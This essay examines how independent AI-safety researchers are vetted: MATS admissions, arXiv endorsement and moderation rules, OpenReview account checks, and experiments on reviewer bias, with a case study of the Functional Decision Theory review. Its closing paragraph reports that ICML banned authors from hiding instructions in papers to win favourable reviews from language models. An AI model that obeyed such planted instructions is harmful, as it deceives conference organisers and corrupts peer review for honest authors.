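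JJ Hepburn, who advised early-career researchers at the organisation AI Safety Support, described some people as "capable, but unassessably so". Someone may learn a great deal from years of reading LessWrong, but those years are weak evidence on an application. When Hepburn talked to people who had applied for a job he was advertising, including those he had rejected, he learned things that changed his ranking. An applicant might have written that he belonged to a group he had founded. Another had assumed that Hepburn would look him up online. People with a doctorate or a well-known employer are less likely to lose out like this, because a funder can learn a lot from that one line on a form.

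Small differences can also accumulate. Hepburn pointed out that someone who ranks 53rd for 50 places loses both the place and the advantage it would have brought in the next competition. He knew applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund who had received no feedback and wouldn't apply again. A university student can ask a supervisor why a paper failed, but an independent researcher who is rejected without explanation may not know whether to change the idea, the writing or the referees.

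Grant applications tend to ask what the person would do without the money, because a grant achieves little if the work would happen anyway. A formerly funded researcher said in the interviews that the most resourceful applicants always have good alternatives, so this question can count against the most promising people.

One interviewee thought funders should be far less selective. He argued that removing the weakest 5% of alignment researchers would have removed only about ten people, and that $10 billion would pay for 166,666 years of work at $60,000 a year. This assumes that money is the scarce resource. Another interviewee thought vetting was the bottleneck. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". If assessors' time is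 scarce, relying on recommendations is a sensible way to save it, but it disadvantages capable people whom nobody in the network has met.

### Getting into MATS

MATS's early history shows the same trade-off. Kidd took part in its pilot, which had no open applications and drew on people nominated from an introductory course in AI safety. The programme now takes open applications, and about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026). MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time for the summer 2026 cohort. Previously, each research stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared topic) reviewed its own applicants.

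For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS first had applicants fill in a general form with their background, short written answers, and contact details for two referees. In the summer round, a language model graded an early screening test. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a task specifically allows it, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* warns that breaking this rule can lead to disqualification.

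People who pass the first stage take further tests. Those who want to run experiments complete one or two standard assessments of technical skill and "research taste", roughly the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. They then apply to particular streams and rank them. Some mentors set their own tasks, and MATS tells applicants that Nanda's takes about 12 hours of research. Most streams interview finalists. MATS contacts referees late in the process and sends them its own questions, so applicants don't depend on a referee's skill at writing letters.

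Kidd prefers tasks like Nanda's because they come closest to the actual research. He admitted that other streams rely on less specific evidence, such as a CV review and a coding test, though he thought MATS did no worse at this than the rest of the industry. A research task gives someone with little on their CV the best chance, since the mentor can judge the work itself. Applicants can also show the result to other people if MATS rejects them. But a student on holiday can spare 12 unpaid hours much more easily than a parent with a full-time job.

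Successful applicants then do research under their mentor. In summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. The autumn programme lasts 10 weeks and pays $5,000 a month. MATS told applicants that each fellow also has a research manager, who checks on progress, comments on plans and can help with publication. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. Fellows are not MATS employees, and a third party provides their grants.

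A successful fellow leaves with a finished piece of work and a mentor who can vouch for it. MATS reported that 75% of the 36 people in the extension that followed the winter 2023–24 programme published a paper, a forum post or code, and 57% of those (about 15 people) had work accepted at a conference. Kidd warned that a fellowship without a strong result at the end is often not enough to get a job.

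### Admission rates, degrees and later jobs

MATS's admission rate depends on who counts as an applicant. Kidd said that the latest programme had taken 4–5% of those who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who then applied to particular streams. For summer 2026, 120 fellows out of 2,200 applicants would be 5.5%. Transformer's comparison with Harvard is fair for the lower figures. Kidd also recalled, though he wasn't certain, that the Anthropic Fellows programme had a rate of about 2%, which he put down to Anthropic's fame and the smaller number of places.

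Estimates of how fast applications have grown vary widely. Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold increase in three years, or about 2.7 times a year. Kidd gave annual growth of 1.4 to 1.7 times, or about three to five times over three years. MATS's counts, 1,184 applicants for cohort 6.0 and about 2,200 for cohort 10.0 two years later, imply growth of roughly 1.4 times a year if both count applicants at the same stage. Transformer's figure may be higher because it started from a very small early cohort. Even Kidd's lower rate is faster than the growth of the field, which he put at about 25% a year, so competition for jobs should get tougher.

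Kidd said that about 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree, mostly because they are still undergraduates, and that about 15% already have a doctorate. The median fellow is 27, and the oldest was between 55 and 60.

By Kidd's count, 80% of the programme's 446 former fellows have gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He included independent researchers living on grants, whose positions are not really permanent, and this can make a large difference. In December 2024, 33% of that year's extension cohort were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found work. They had left the programme only about five months earlier, so some probably found jobs later.

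Surveys of former fellows have the opposite weakness, because people who have done well are more likely to answer. MATS (2026) gave that warning about its own survey of 123 former fellows. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people from several programmes, but only those who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Its author partly relied on his own judgement of who worked in AI safety, and described the results as a rough guide. None of these figures measures how much a fellowship adds, since MATS picks people who were already likely to succeed. Comparing the last people admitted with the first people rejected would be a better test.

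### A fellowship as a credential

Kidd said that MATS tries to give people credibility, though not formal accreditation, through a senior researcher's reference, a demanding selection process, and a paper or other piece of work. The selection process works like a credential, since an employer who sees MATS on a CV can infer that the person passed difficult tests. The other two are better evidence, because a mentor who has watched someone work for months can describe their strengths and faults, and anyone can read the paper.

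A fellowship takes less time and money than a doctorate, but a good idea isn't always enough to get in. MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates already have a record of relevant research or skill and "credible references". Kidd said that a reference from an important person was key, and that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average. A self-taught researcher may therefore need a respected referee to get in, even if she is applying in order to find one. Kidd advised many people to stay at university and finish a doctorate. Others can build a record through smaller programmes first.

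MATS says it welcomes people whom traditional pipelines overlook, and about half its fellows come from abroad. But it can't take anyone under 18, and few people with a mortgage or children can live on $5,000 a month for 10 weeks with no job at the end. Researchers whose subject doesn't match any mentor's interests have little chance, however good they are. In summer 2026, about 2,080 applicants didn't get a place. Some of them were probably about as good as the last person admitted, but they didn't get a mentor's reference.

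## Getting onto preprint servers and into submission systems

Applicants whom MATS rejects can still write papers, and most will want to post them on arXiv, where people can read a paper that hasn't passed peer review. Each paper also gets a permanent address and a date, so other authors can cite it. Applicants could make the same argument in a forum post, but few people besides the forum's regular readers would find it.

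arXiv replaced a system that ran on personal contacts. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalled that in the 1980s the major institutes posted each week's preprints (papers not yet through peer review) only to their friends. Harvard would send a single copy to Princeton or Berkeley, but not to every university. In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote scripts that automated the exchange, and readers no longer needed friends at the right institute. New authors often still need a contact, because arXiv requires an established author to vouch for them. It calls this endorsement.

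### How endorsement works

arXiv requires authors to get an endorsement before posting their first paper in a subject category. It uses endorsements to check that contributors belong to the scientific community, at much lower cost than peer review. An endorsed author can submit, but moderators can still reject the paper or move it to another category.

Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the same subject area and claimed authorship of them on arXiv. The number varies by subject, and arXiv set it so that anyone who has been active in a field for a few years should qualify. arXiv counts only papers submitted to it between three months and five years earlier, so a respected writer on the Alignment Forum who has never posted to arXiv can't endorse anyone.

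The author starts a submission, receives an endorsement request by email, and forwards it to a possible endorser. Each paper's page on arXiv has a link that shows which of its authors can endorse. arXiv advises newcomers to ask someone who knows both them and the subject, and suggests that graduate students ask their thesis adviser. It also tells them not to email large numbers of people at once or ask the same person repeatedly. Someone without contacts therefore has to write to strangers, a few at a time.

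The endorser should either know the author or see the paper. arXiv expects endorsers to check that the paper suits the subject area, but not to read it in detail or check that it is correct. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or if the work has no connection with current research in it. A paper on alignment that cites only forum posts could fail the second test even if its argument is good.

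An endorser who doesn't want to help can ignore the request or formally refuse it. arXiv records a formal refusal as a negative vote but doesn't tell the author, who may never learn whether a silent professor refused or missed the email. One positive endorsement is enough, so an author who is refused can ask someone else, unless arXiv's administrators act on the negative vote. Authors without an endorser can still post the paper on their own website or submit it to a journal.

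Because arXiv requires so little of endorsers, they can add their own conditions. Martin Monperrus, an academic who receives many requests and says generative AI has increased them, publishes his conditions. A stranger must send him a complete draft of the paper and a link to a LinkedIn profile with an identity-verification badge. Monperrus skims the draft, then uses an automated AI review to check its basic soundness, clarity and fit with the subject. He endorses the author only if all three steps succeed.

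Monperrus doesn't ask for a degree or an employer, so his conditions are unusually open to independent researchers. He is stricter than arXiv, though, in requiring proof of identity from strangers and a check on soundness. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym, as many forum writers do, would fail the identity check. Other established authors are less patient, and at least one astronomer refuses every request because there are too many to sort through.

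### The change of 21 January 2026

Until January 2026, a newcomer to arXiv with an email address at a recognised university or research institution could usually post without an endorser. The science journalist Jones (2026) reported that arXiv ended this practice on 21 January. Even with an institutional address, first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established author in their own field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt.

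arXiv still grants some endorsements automatically. *Math Endorsement*, its help page for mathematics, sets two conditions: the author must have claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted, and must have an institutional email address. Authors who have claimed papers but use a personal address have to switch to an institutional one. Some copies of arXiv's general help page still describe the old rule, under which most authors from known institutions got an automatic endorsement.

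| Newcomer to a subject area | Before 21 January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Personal email address, no earlier arXiv paper | Needs an endorser | Needs an endorser |
| Institutional address, no earlier arXiv paper | Usually exempt | Needs an endorser |
| Institutional address and a claimed paper submitted by a co-author | Usually exempt | May be exempt |

The new requirement therefore affected newcomers who had an institution, such as first-year doctoral students, most of whom can ask a supervisor. It did not change the formal position of self-taught researchers with personal email addresses.

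Some independent researchers nevertheless saw the rule as a new barrier. The pseudonymous Hacker News commenter mindcrime was distressed by how much harder a first submission would be for people outside academia, but supported arXiv's reasons and thought the change was probably worthwhile. This concern overstates the direct effect, since people outside academia already needed an endorser. The rule could still affect them indirectly, because newcomers from universities now need endorsers too, and strangers who write to the same professors may wait longer for an answer.

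Complaints about the old rule show that it was already a serious obstacle. *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces an independent researcher's exchange with arXiv's support staff from 11 to 16 January, just before the change. The researcher argued that endorsement disadvantages people without institutional ties, and proposed that arXiv accept their papers provisionally while its staff reviewed them. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions and kept no list of endorsers beyond what its site shows.

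The letter claims that arXiv breached American disability law, which applied because Cornell University ran arXiv and received federal money. That is one party's legal opinion, and arXiv became an independent nonprofit in July 2026, so a similar complaint today would need a different basis. The stronger point is that, in practice, arXiv depends on volunteers who have no obligation to help newcomers, and a person they all ignore can't appeal to anyone.

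arXiv's reason for the change was a rising number of fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. Ralph Wijers, who then chaired its editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. A capable newcomer is also junior, and the rule treats both alike until someone looks at the paper.

New authors still face extra scrutiny after they are endorsed. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. A moderator usually glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved, so the author's name can easily count for more than the work. arXiv doesn't give authors feedback on their submissions, so someone whose paper is rejected may not learn what to fix.

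### Review articles and position papers

A second rule affects what newcomers may post. In October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains that moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion.

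The technology news site 404 Media quoted arXiv's complaint that many of the reviews it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv still accepts reviews and position papers that have passed peer review, so 404 Media overstated the change when it reported that arXiv would no longer accept either kind of paper.

This matters a great deal for conceptual alignment research, which reasons about how future AI systems might behave and how people could control them, often without experiments. A moderator could easily classify an essay on why a particular safety plan would fail as a position paper, which arXiv will consider only after it has passed peer review. Someone who has trained a small model and measured the result can post the paper as soon as it is ready.

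The rule is the same for professors and self-taught authors, but professors have probably written for conferences before, and many safety researchers outside universities haven't. A newcomer with a conceptual argument may now need both an endorser and an accepted paper to post on arXiv. Posting on a forum remains much quicker, which gives such authors another reason to write mainly for people who already share their interests.

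### The ban for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if they submitted papers containing AI output they had not checked. Authors may still use AI tools. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv acts only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. arXiv uses an algorithm to detect suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. Sigurðsson described the policy as stricter enforcement of existing standards.

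Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In some cases arXiv then accepts only their peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts this condition after three such papers. An independent researcher who finishes one paper a year could need three more years to regain normal access.

arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to the paper. For a collaboration of thousands it would leave the main punishment to the team itself, although it might still suspend the person who submitted the paper. A lone author has no such intermediary. But anyone can avoid the ban by opening every reference and reading the final text, which takes care and not a degree. Unlike endorsement, the rule penalises something the author did.

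The Next Web noted that the ban would catch only the most careless authors and miss fluent papers with false claims or invented data. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted arXiv could enforce it at scale. If arXiv can't detect polished nonsense directly, its moderators have more reason to rely on who the author is, much as LessWrong's moderators do with AI-assisted posts, and this could hurt honest newcomers.

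arXiv also has a rule against false affiliations. *Identity and Affiliation* says that a claimed affiliation should be current, for example through physical presence, funding or an email address, and that misrepresenting one can lead to immediate and permanent suspension. Someone who has left a university or finished a fellowship shouldn't keep listing it to look more credible.

### More papers, and a monthly limit

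arXiv's rules respond to an enormous increase in volume. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly figure took eight years to double the first time and two years the second. The latest month also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions. *Spinout FAQ* put arXiv's staff at nearly 30. The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, reported that submissions to the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

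The January rule did not stop this growth, though submissions might have risen faster without it. An endorsement requirement for newcomers can't restrain people who have already posted, and Boboris pointed to a sharp rise in submissions per author. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

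Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has temporarily limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators spend time on them too. A paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. Someone who works alone can't do that, but few careful researchers finish more than two papers a month by themselves. For most independent researchers, the limit matters much less than finding a first endorser.

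### Accounts on OpenReview

Most machine-learning conferences take submissions through the website OpenReview, so researchers usually need an account there. They don't need an endorser, but the activation time depends on their email address. According to *Signing up for OpenReview*, accounts with public email addresses, such as Gmail, can take up to two weeks to activate. OpenReview immediately activates accounts with an address at a recognised university or employer. Staff at a small nonprofit whose address isn't recognised can ask OpenReview to add it.

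*Expediting Profile Activation* recommends that people already waiting add a school or company address to the pending account, which doesn't help those who have neither, and warns against opening a second account. *Sign up for Openreview* (2025), instructions to authors from the bioinformatics conference InCoB, confirmed that independent researchers may use personal addresses but that OpenReview moderates all sign-ups that use them.

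A two-week delay matters little to researchers who plan ahead, but it can make someone who registers a few days before a deadline miss it. One unaffiliated co-author may hold up a whole team. According to *Peer review in computer science*, on the discussion site CSPaper, NeurIPS 2025 required a complete profile from every author by the deadline, including affiliations for the past three years, publications, and relations such as advisers and frequent co-authors. This is a forum's account, not the conference's own rules, but authors can prepare by registering early. A self-taught researcher may have little to enter under advisers or publications.

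Conferences have good reason to check accounts, since dishonest researchers have created false identities to review their friends' papers. But an institutional address is a poor test of honesty. In 94 cases of fake reviewer profiles, every account had a verified email address, and even trusted domains can be abused. Many legitimate researchers have no institutional address or prefer not to use one.

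Having a paper accepted can also be expensive. Conferences commonly expect at least one author to register, and a university or company will often pay the registration fee and travel costs. Independent researchers have to pay from a grant or savings, so they would do well to include conference costs in grant applications before they have a paper to present.

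## How academic reviewers treat the work

Anyone with an OpenReview account can submit to the same conferences as a professor, so reviewers are often the first academics to judge a self-taught researcher's work. How much they know about her depends on the conference's rules and on whether she has already posted the paper publicly.

### What a reviewer can see

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, authors also remove their names and institutions from the manuscript, and the submission system hides them from reviewers. NeurIPS uses double-blind review, and ICLR has done so since 2018.

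Even single-blind reviewers may never learn whether an author has a doctorate. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that single-blind reviewers at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, saw a list of submissions with the authors' names and links to any homepages. A further page gave their affiliations. To learn that an author had no doctorate, a reviewer would have had to open the homepage. Reviewers mostly learn from names and institutions how famous the authors are and where they work.

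Double-blind review works only if reviewers don't find the paper elsewhere. ICLR lets authors post preprints before they submit. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, found that authors posted 54.9% of papers after the conference's decision in 2018, the first double-blind year, up from 12.3% in 2017. Many authors apparently waited in order to stay anonymous, but about 45% of the 2018 papers were public before the decision. A reviewer who searches for the title of such a paper finds the authors' names on its arXiv page. A LessWrong post about the same result reveals more, because it also leads to everything else the author has written there.

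Reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous paper. Tomkins and colleagues cited work in which a program identified the author 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time if the author had at least 100 earlier publications. Blinding is therefore least reliable for well-known authors. A newcomer's name is more likely to stay hidden, but a reviewer may still be able to tell which community she comes from if most of her references are forum posts.

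### Experiments with famous and unknown names

Tomkins and colleagues randomly divided the WSDM reviewers into two halves, one of which could see the authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half, though 47 papers received only three reviews. The team then tested whether reviewers who saw the names favoured certain authors, after adjusting for the blinded reviewers' scores for the same papers.

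Having a famous author, meaning someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications, multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable score by 1.63. An author from one of the top 50 computer science universities multiplied them by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. If a paper had a 25% chance of a favourable score, a famous author would raise that to about 35%, and an author from one of the four companies to about 41%.

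These figures may be too high. The blinded scores were a weak measure of quality, since scores from two blinded reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors really do write better papers, some of the quality that the blinded reviewers missed will look like an effect of fame. On the other hand, even the reviewers who could see authors' names in the system read manuscripts that omitted them, which probably weakened the effect. The experiment also ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it did not measure how many acceptance decisions changed.

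Reviewers who could see authors' names volunteered to review fewer papers (19.9 on average, compared with 24.9) and leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. An unknown author may therefore get reviewers who are less interested in the subject.

The most relevant result for researchers outside universities is that Tomkins and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of academic affiliation on reviewers' scores. They classed a paper as academic if most of its authors worked at academic institutions, and put companies, government bodies, nonprofits and unaffiliated people in the other group. With the other factors held constant, academic papers had 1.07 times the odds of a favourable score. The plausible range runs from about 0.7 to 1.7, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage or disadvantage. It is also weak evidence about independent researchers,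 because they were grouped with employees of large institutions.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a single paper to avoid the problem of measuring quality. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate. Smith had about 54,000 Google Scholar citations and Inoua had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so their affiliation could not explain any difference. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers couldn't look it up.

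The cleanest comparison comes from 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author and who saw a name, if at all, only on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua (research associate) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

If an editor asked two such reviewers and rejected the paper if either recommended rejection, it would get past them about 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's. Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although the data and conclusions were the same in every copy.

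Inoua's disadvantage shrank when the invitation itself gave his name. The reviewers who accepted that invitation were milder, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those of reviewers who never saw a name. Smith's advantage remained. Huber and colleagues therefore thought it premature to advise little-known authors to retitle their preprints and submit them to double-blind journals.

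This experiment tested the effect of an author's fame rather than outsider status, since Inoua had university ties. *Pandora's Box*, an article that discusses the study, describes him as one of Smith's former doctoral students.

### What changed at ICLR

Sun and colleagues studied the effect of double-blind review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that adopted it in 2018. They divided each year's papers into thirds by their authors' citations. The third with the most-cited authors scored lower in 2018 than in 2017, while scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly. No group's scores changed significantly between 2018 and 2019.

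Blinding therefore seems to have removed a bonus for famous authors without measurably helping unknown ones. Acceptances did not change significantly. Sun and colleagues thought many of the famous authors' papers were good enough to get in without the bonus. By their count, the conference accepted about half of submissions at the time. At today's more selective conferences, more papers by famous authors may be close to the threshold, so blinding could make more difference. The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because other things may have changed between the two years.

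A coarser scoring scale may have helped more. In 2020, ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores, and the link between an author's citations and acceptance weakened significantly. With so few scores, a reviewer who wants to favor a name she trusts has to move the paper into a different category.

Blinding might also hurt some unusual work. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that blinded reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. They acknowledged that blinded reviewers might instead have been harsher towards novel papers, which often take longer to attract citations. A famous author's name can sometimes persuade reviewers to take a risk on such a paper. If blinding does make reviewers harsher towards novelty, an alignment paper on an unfamiliar question could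 suffer even though nobody knows who wrote it.

### Newcomers and people outside universities

Seeber and Bacchelli (2017), in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, compared 21,535 papers from 71 computing conferences, about half of which used double-blind review. They counted a paper as a newcomer's if none of its authors had published more than two earlier papers at that conference. After adjusting for conference size, age and reputation, the odds that an accepted paper came from newcomers were 1.5 times higher at double-blind conferences.

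Double-blind conferences did not accept more newcomers to computing as a whole, however. The largest difference was that they accepted more people who had published a great deal elsewhere and were new only to that conference. This would help a physicist or statistician moving into AI safety more than a self-taught engineer with one paper. Seeber and Bacchelli had no data on rejected papers, so different kinds of people may have submitted to each type of conference. They counted even people with up to 41 publications as newcomers to computing, but a stricter limit of 18 gave the same result.

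Tomkins and colleagues summarised two older experiments that deal more directly with institutions. In one, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to the American Economic Review to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors from outside academia did better when reviewers knew who they were. Many economists outside universities presumably worked for institutions that reviewers respected, so the result may not apply to someone with no institution.

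Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them, under false names and invented institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers recognised three. Journals rejected eight of the other nine, often because reviewers saw serious flaws in the methods. This is limited evidence of bias against unknown researchers and institutions, because nobody resubmitted the same articles under the original names, and a second set of reviewers often disagrees with the first.

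None of these studies varied an author's degree. They tested fame, past publications or institutions, and the evidence that reviewers favour famous authors is much stronger than the evidence that they penalise people outside universities. *The present and future of peer review*, a more recent survey, covers similar biases and also reports that reviewers tend to judge papers more favourably when they share a "scientific lineage" with the author, meaning descent from the same teachers. Someone who never had a doctoral adviser has no such lineage. The finding is a correlation, though, and reviewers with the same training may also agree about what makes good work.

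### Reviewers who distrust the ideas

Double-blind review hides a paper's author but not its ideas, and some academics distrust ideas from LessWrong. According to Transformer, the forum has historically endorsed some claims without enough support, such as that AIs will be "rational agents" and that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Krueger, the AI professor at Montreal, wrote on the forum that such claims lead some established researchers to conclude that its users are "at the peak of 'mount stupid'", meaning that they know a little about a subject and greatly overrate their knowledge.

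Krueger was describing colleagues he knew and gave no figures, so it isn't clear how many reviewers think this. Those who do would probably mark down a blinded paper that takes such claims for granted. That isn't necessarily prejudice, since a reviewer can reasonably ask for an argument where a forum reader would accept a link. An author who has written only for the forum may not realise that the argument is missing. Such authors often told Krueger that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and blinding doesn't fix that.

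Language researchers make a more specific complaint, that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. A reviewer can prove this about a particular paper by naming the earlier work, and the author can check the reference and respond. An author can correct this fault with a few days' reading, but can't correct a bad reputation that way.

The two groups have also begun to mix. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quoted, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that some academic language researchers had moved into interpretability because students needed supervisors and funders needed people to fund. More reviewers should now know both bodies of work, which makes them well placed to notice when an author knows only one.

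### A philosopher referees "Functional Decision Theory"

Referee reports are usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a reviewer objected to a paper or to its author. One exception is the review of *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a new account of rational choice. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named Yudkowsky as a senior researcher there and Soares as its executive director. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz confirmed that he had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published most of his objections. The paper had been online under its authors' names since October 2017, so anyone who looked up the title could identify them.

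An example from Schwarz helps explain the theory. A demon who usually predicts people's choices correctly offers a person two transparent boxes. The left box always contains $1,000. The right box contains $1 million if she has predicted that the person will take only that box, and nothing if she has predicted that the person will take both.

On causal decision theory, the most popular account among specialists, people should compare what each act would cause. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both brings $1,000 more than taking only the right-hand one. But if the demon is right 99% of the time, people who always take only the right-hand box will average $990,000, and people who always take both will average $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that taking one box is rational. They proposed that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function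 and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. The demon's prediction depends on the same function, so she should include it in the calculation.

Schwarz rejected this conclusion. He also objected to the new theory's advice in a case where a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The theory tells her to refuse, because people known to refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He called this insane, since she is already being blackmailed. He added that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He said his disagreement was no reason to reject the paper, because published papers rarely convince him.

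Schwarz's most serious objection to the substance concerned the central step of the theory. The output of a mathematical function is a mathematical fact, so an agent who imagines a different output is imagining something impossible, like 7 being an even number. In ordinary logic, anything follows from an impossibility. If the function recommended taking both boxes, it would be true both that the right-hand box would be empty and that it would contain $1 million, so the agent would have no way to compare her options. Yudkowsky and Soares had marked this as the main open question, but Schwarz worried that they said so little about it.

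He also disputed Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that their theory "outperforms" its rivals. People who already have the boxes in front of them get more by taking both, while people disposed to take one tend to meet fuller boxes. Which group does better depends on the measure, and he thought they had chosen one that suited their theory. He also doubted that they could adapt an existing theorem that supports causal decision theory as easily as they said, because their theory seemed to violate the theorem's opening conditions.

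Other objections concerned the form of the paper. In some passages the agent seemed to consider what would happen if she took an act, and in others what would happen if the theory recommended it. Schwarz suggested wording that would make the account consistent. The paper also left out two close predecessors, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and a proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and most of the detailed versions of the theory it attacked. A doctoral supervisor in the subject would probably have noticed these omissions before submission, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no university co-author who might have done so.

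None of Schwarz's published objections concerned the authors' credentials. He had recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He understood their decision, because the paper had already gone through one round of revision and highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He wrote that the journal rejected it mainly because the presentation was less clear and accurate than it could have been, and not because the authors were outsiders.

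Schwarz, who refereed the paper, already had opinions of Yudkowsky's work. He admired many of the blog posts but had "always struggled" with the writing on decision theory. These opinions may have influenced his review without his knowing it, since the experiment with Smith's paper suggests that a reviewer's opinion of an author can change what he sees in the text. But anyone can check that references are missing and definitions are inconsistent. Schwarz's broader judgement that the paper needed another round is harder to verify, and an admirer might have been more lenient.

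Commenters on Schwarz's post mostly discussed his examples. One argued that an agent who follows the theory could never be blackmailed by a perfect predictor. Schwarz replied that the predictors in his examples could make mistakes. A later commenter passed on a reply from LessWrong, which held that the person being blackmailed might be only a hypothetical version of the real one. These arguments concerned verdicts that Schwarz had already set aside as a matter of intuition, and they did not address the gaps in the mathematics and the literature. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an essay written for LessWrong readers, many people in that community take the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not and had said little about it in public.

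### Whether to submit

A doctoral student in AI safety argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that safety researchers should submit their work to peer review, calling peer review at respected venues the best institution ever invented for "collaborative truth-seeking". His main reason was that nearly every academic discipline has settled on some form of it and governments rely on it when they can. He argued that a small group that thinks it has found something better should therefore expect to be wrong.

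He offered several possible reasons why forum comments are a poor substitute for academic review. Commenters often aren't experts and can't stop a post from appearing, so authors have less reason to answer them. A disagreement may end several replies deep, where few people will read it, and leave the post unchanged. The community may also take for granted premises it has never defended to outsiders. A reviewer like Schwarz, by contrast, can hold up a paper until its authors deal with a missing reference.

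Some researchers reply that ordinary reviewers won't understand arguments about AI risk. The student pointed out that his own paper, which argued that advanced AI would probably cause human extinction under certain conditions, had passed peer review. This shows that reviewers sometimes accept such arguments, but not how many similar papers they have rejected. Others argue that the field could not have started if everybody had ignored unreviewed ideas. The student replied that researchers should investigate any claim that would matter a great deal if true, but that officials and funders should wait for reviewed work before acting on the claim.

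The strongest objection to peer review is the delay. Transformer quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, saying that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't be "standing around writing". The length of the delay depends on how many attempts a paper needs. If a paper has a one-in-four chance at each conference and each committee judges it independently, it has a 58% chance of being accepted within three attempts, which take nine months at three months each. A weak paper will do worse, because some of its faults will be obvious to every committee.

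Reviews can also be poor. Transformer reported that overworked academics increasingly hand their unpaid reviewing to ChatGPT. ICML added a statement to its ethics page condemning the practice, and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a model. An independent researcher who waits months for comments written by a chatbot gains little, since she could have asked one herself.

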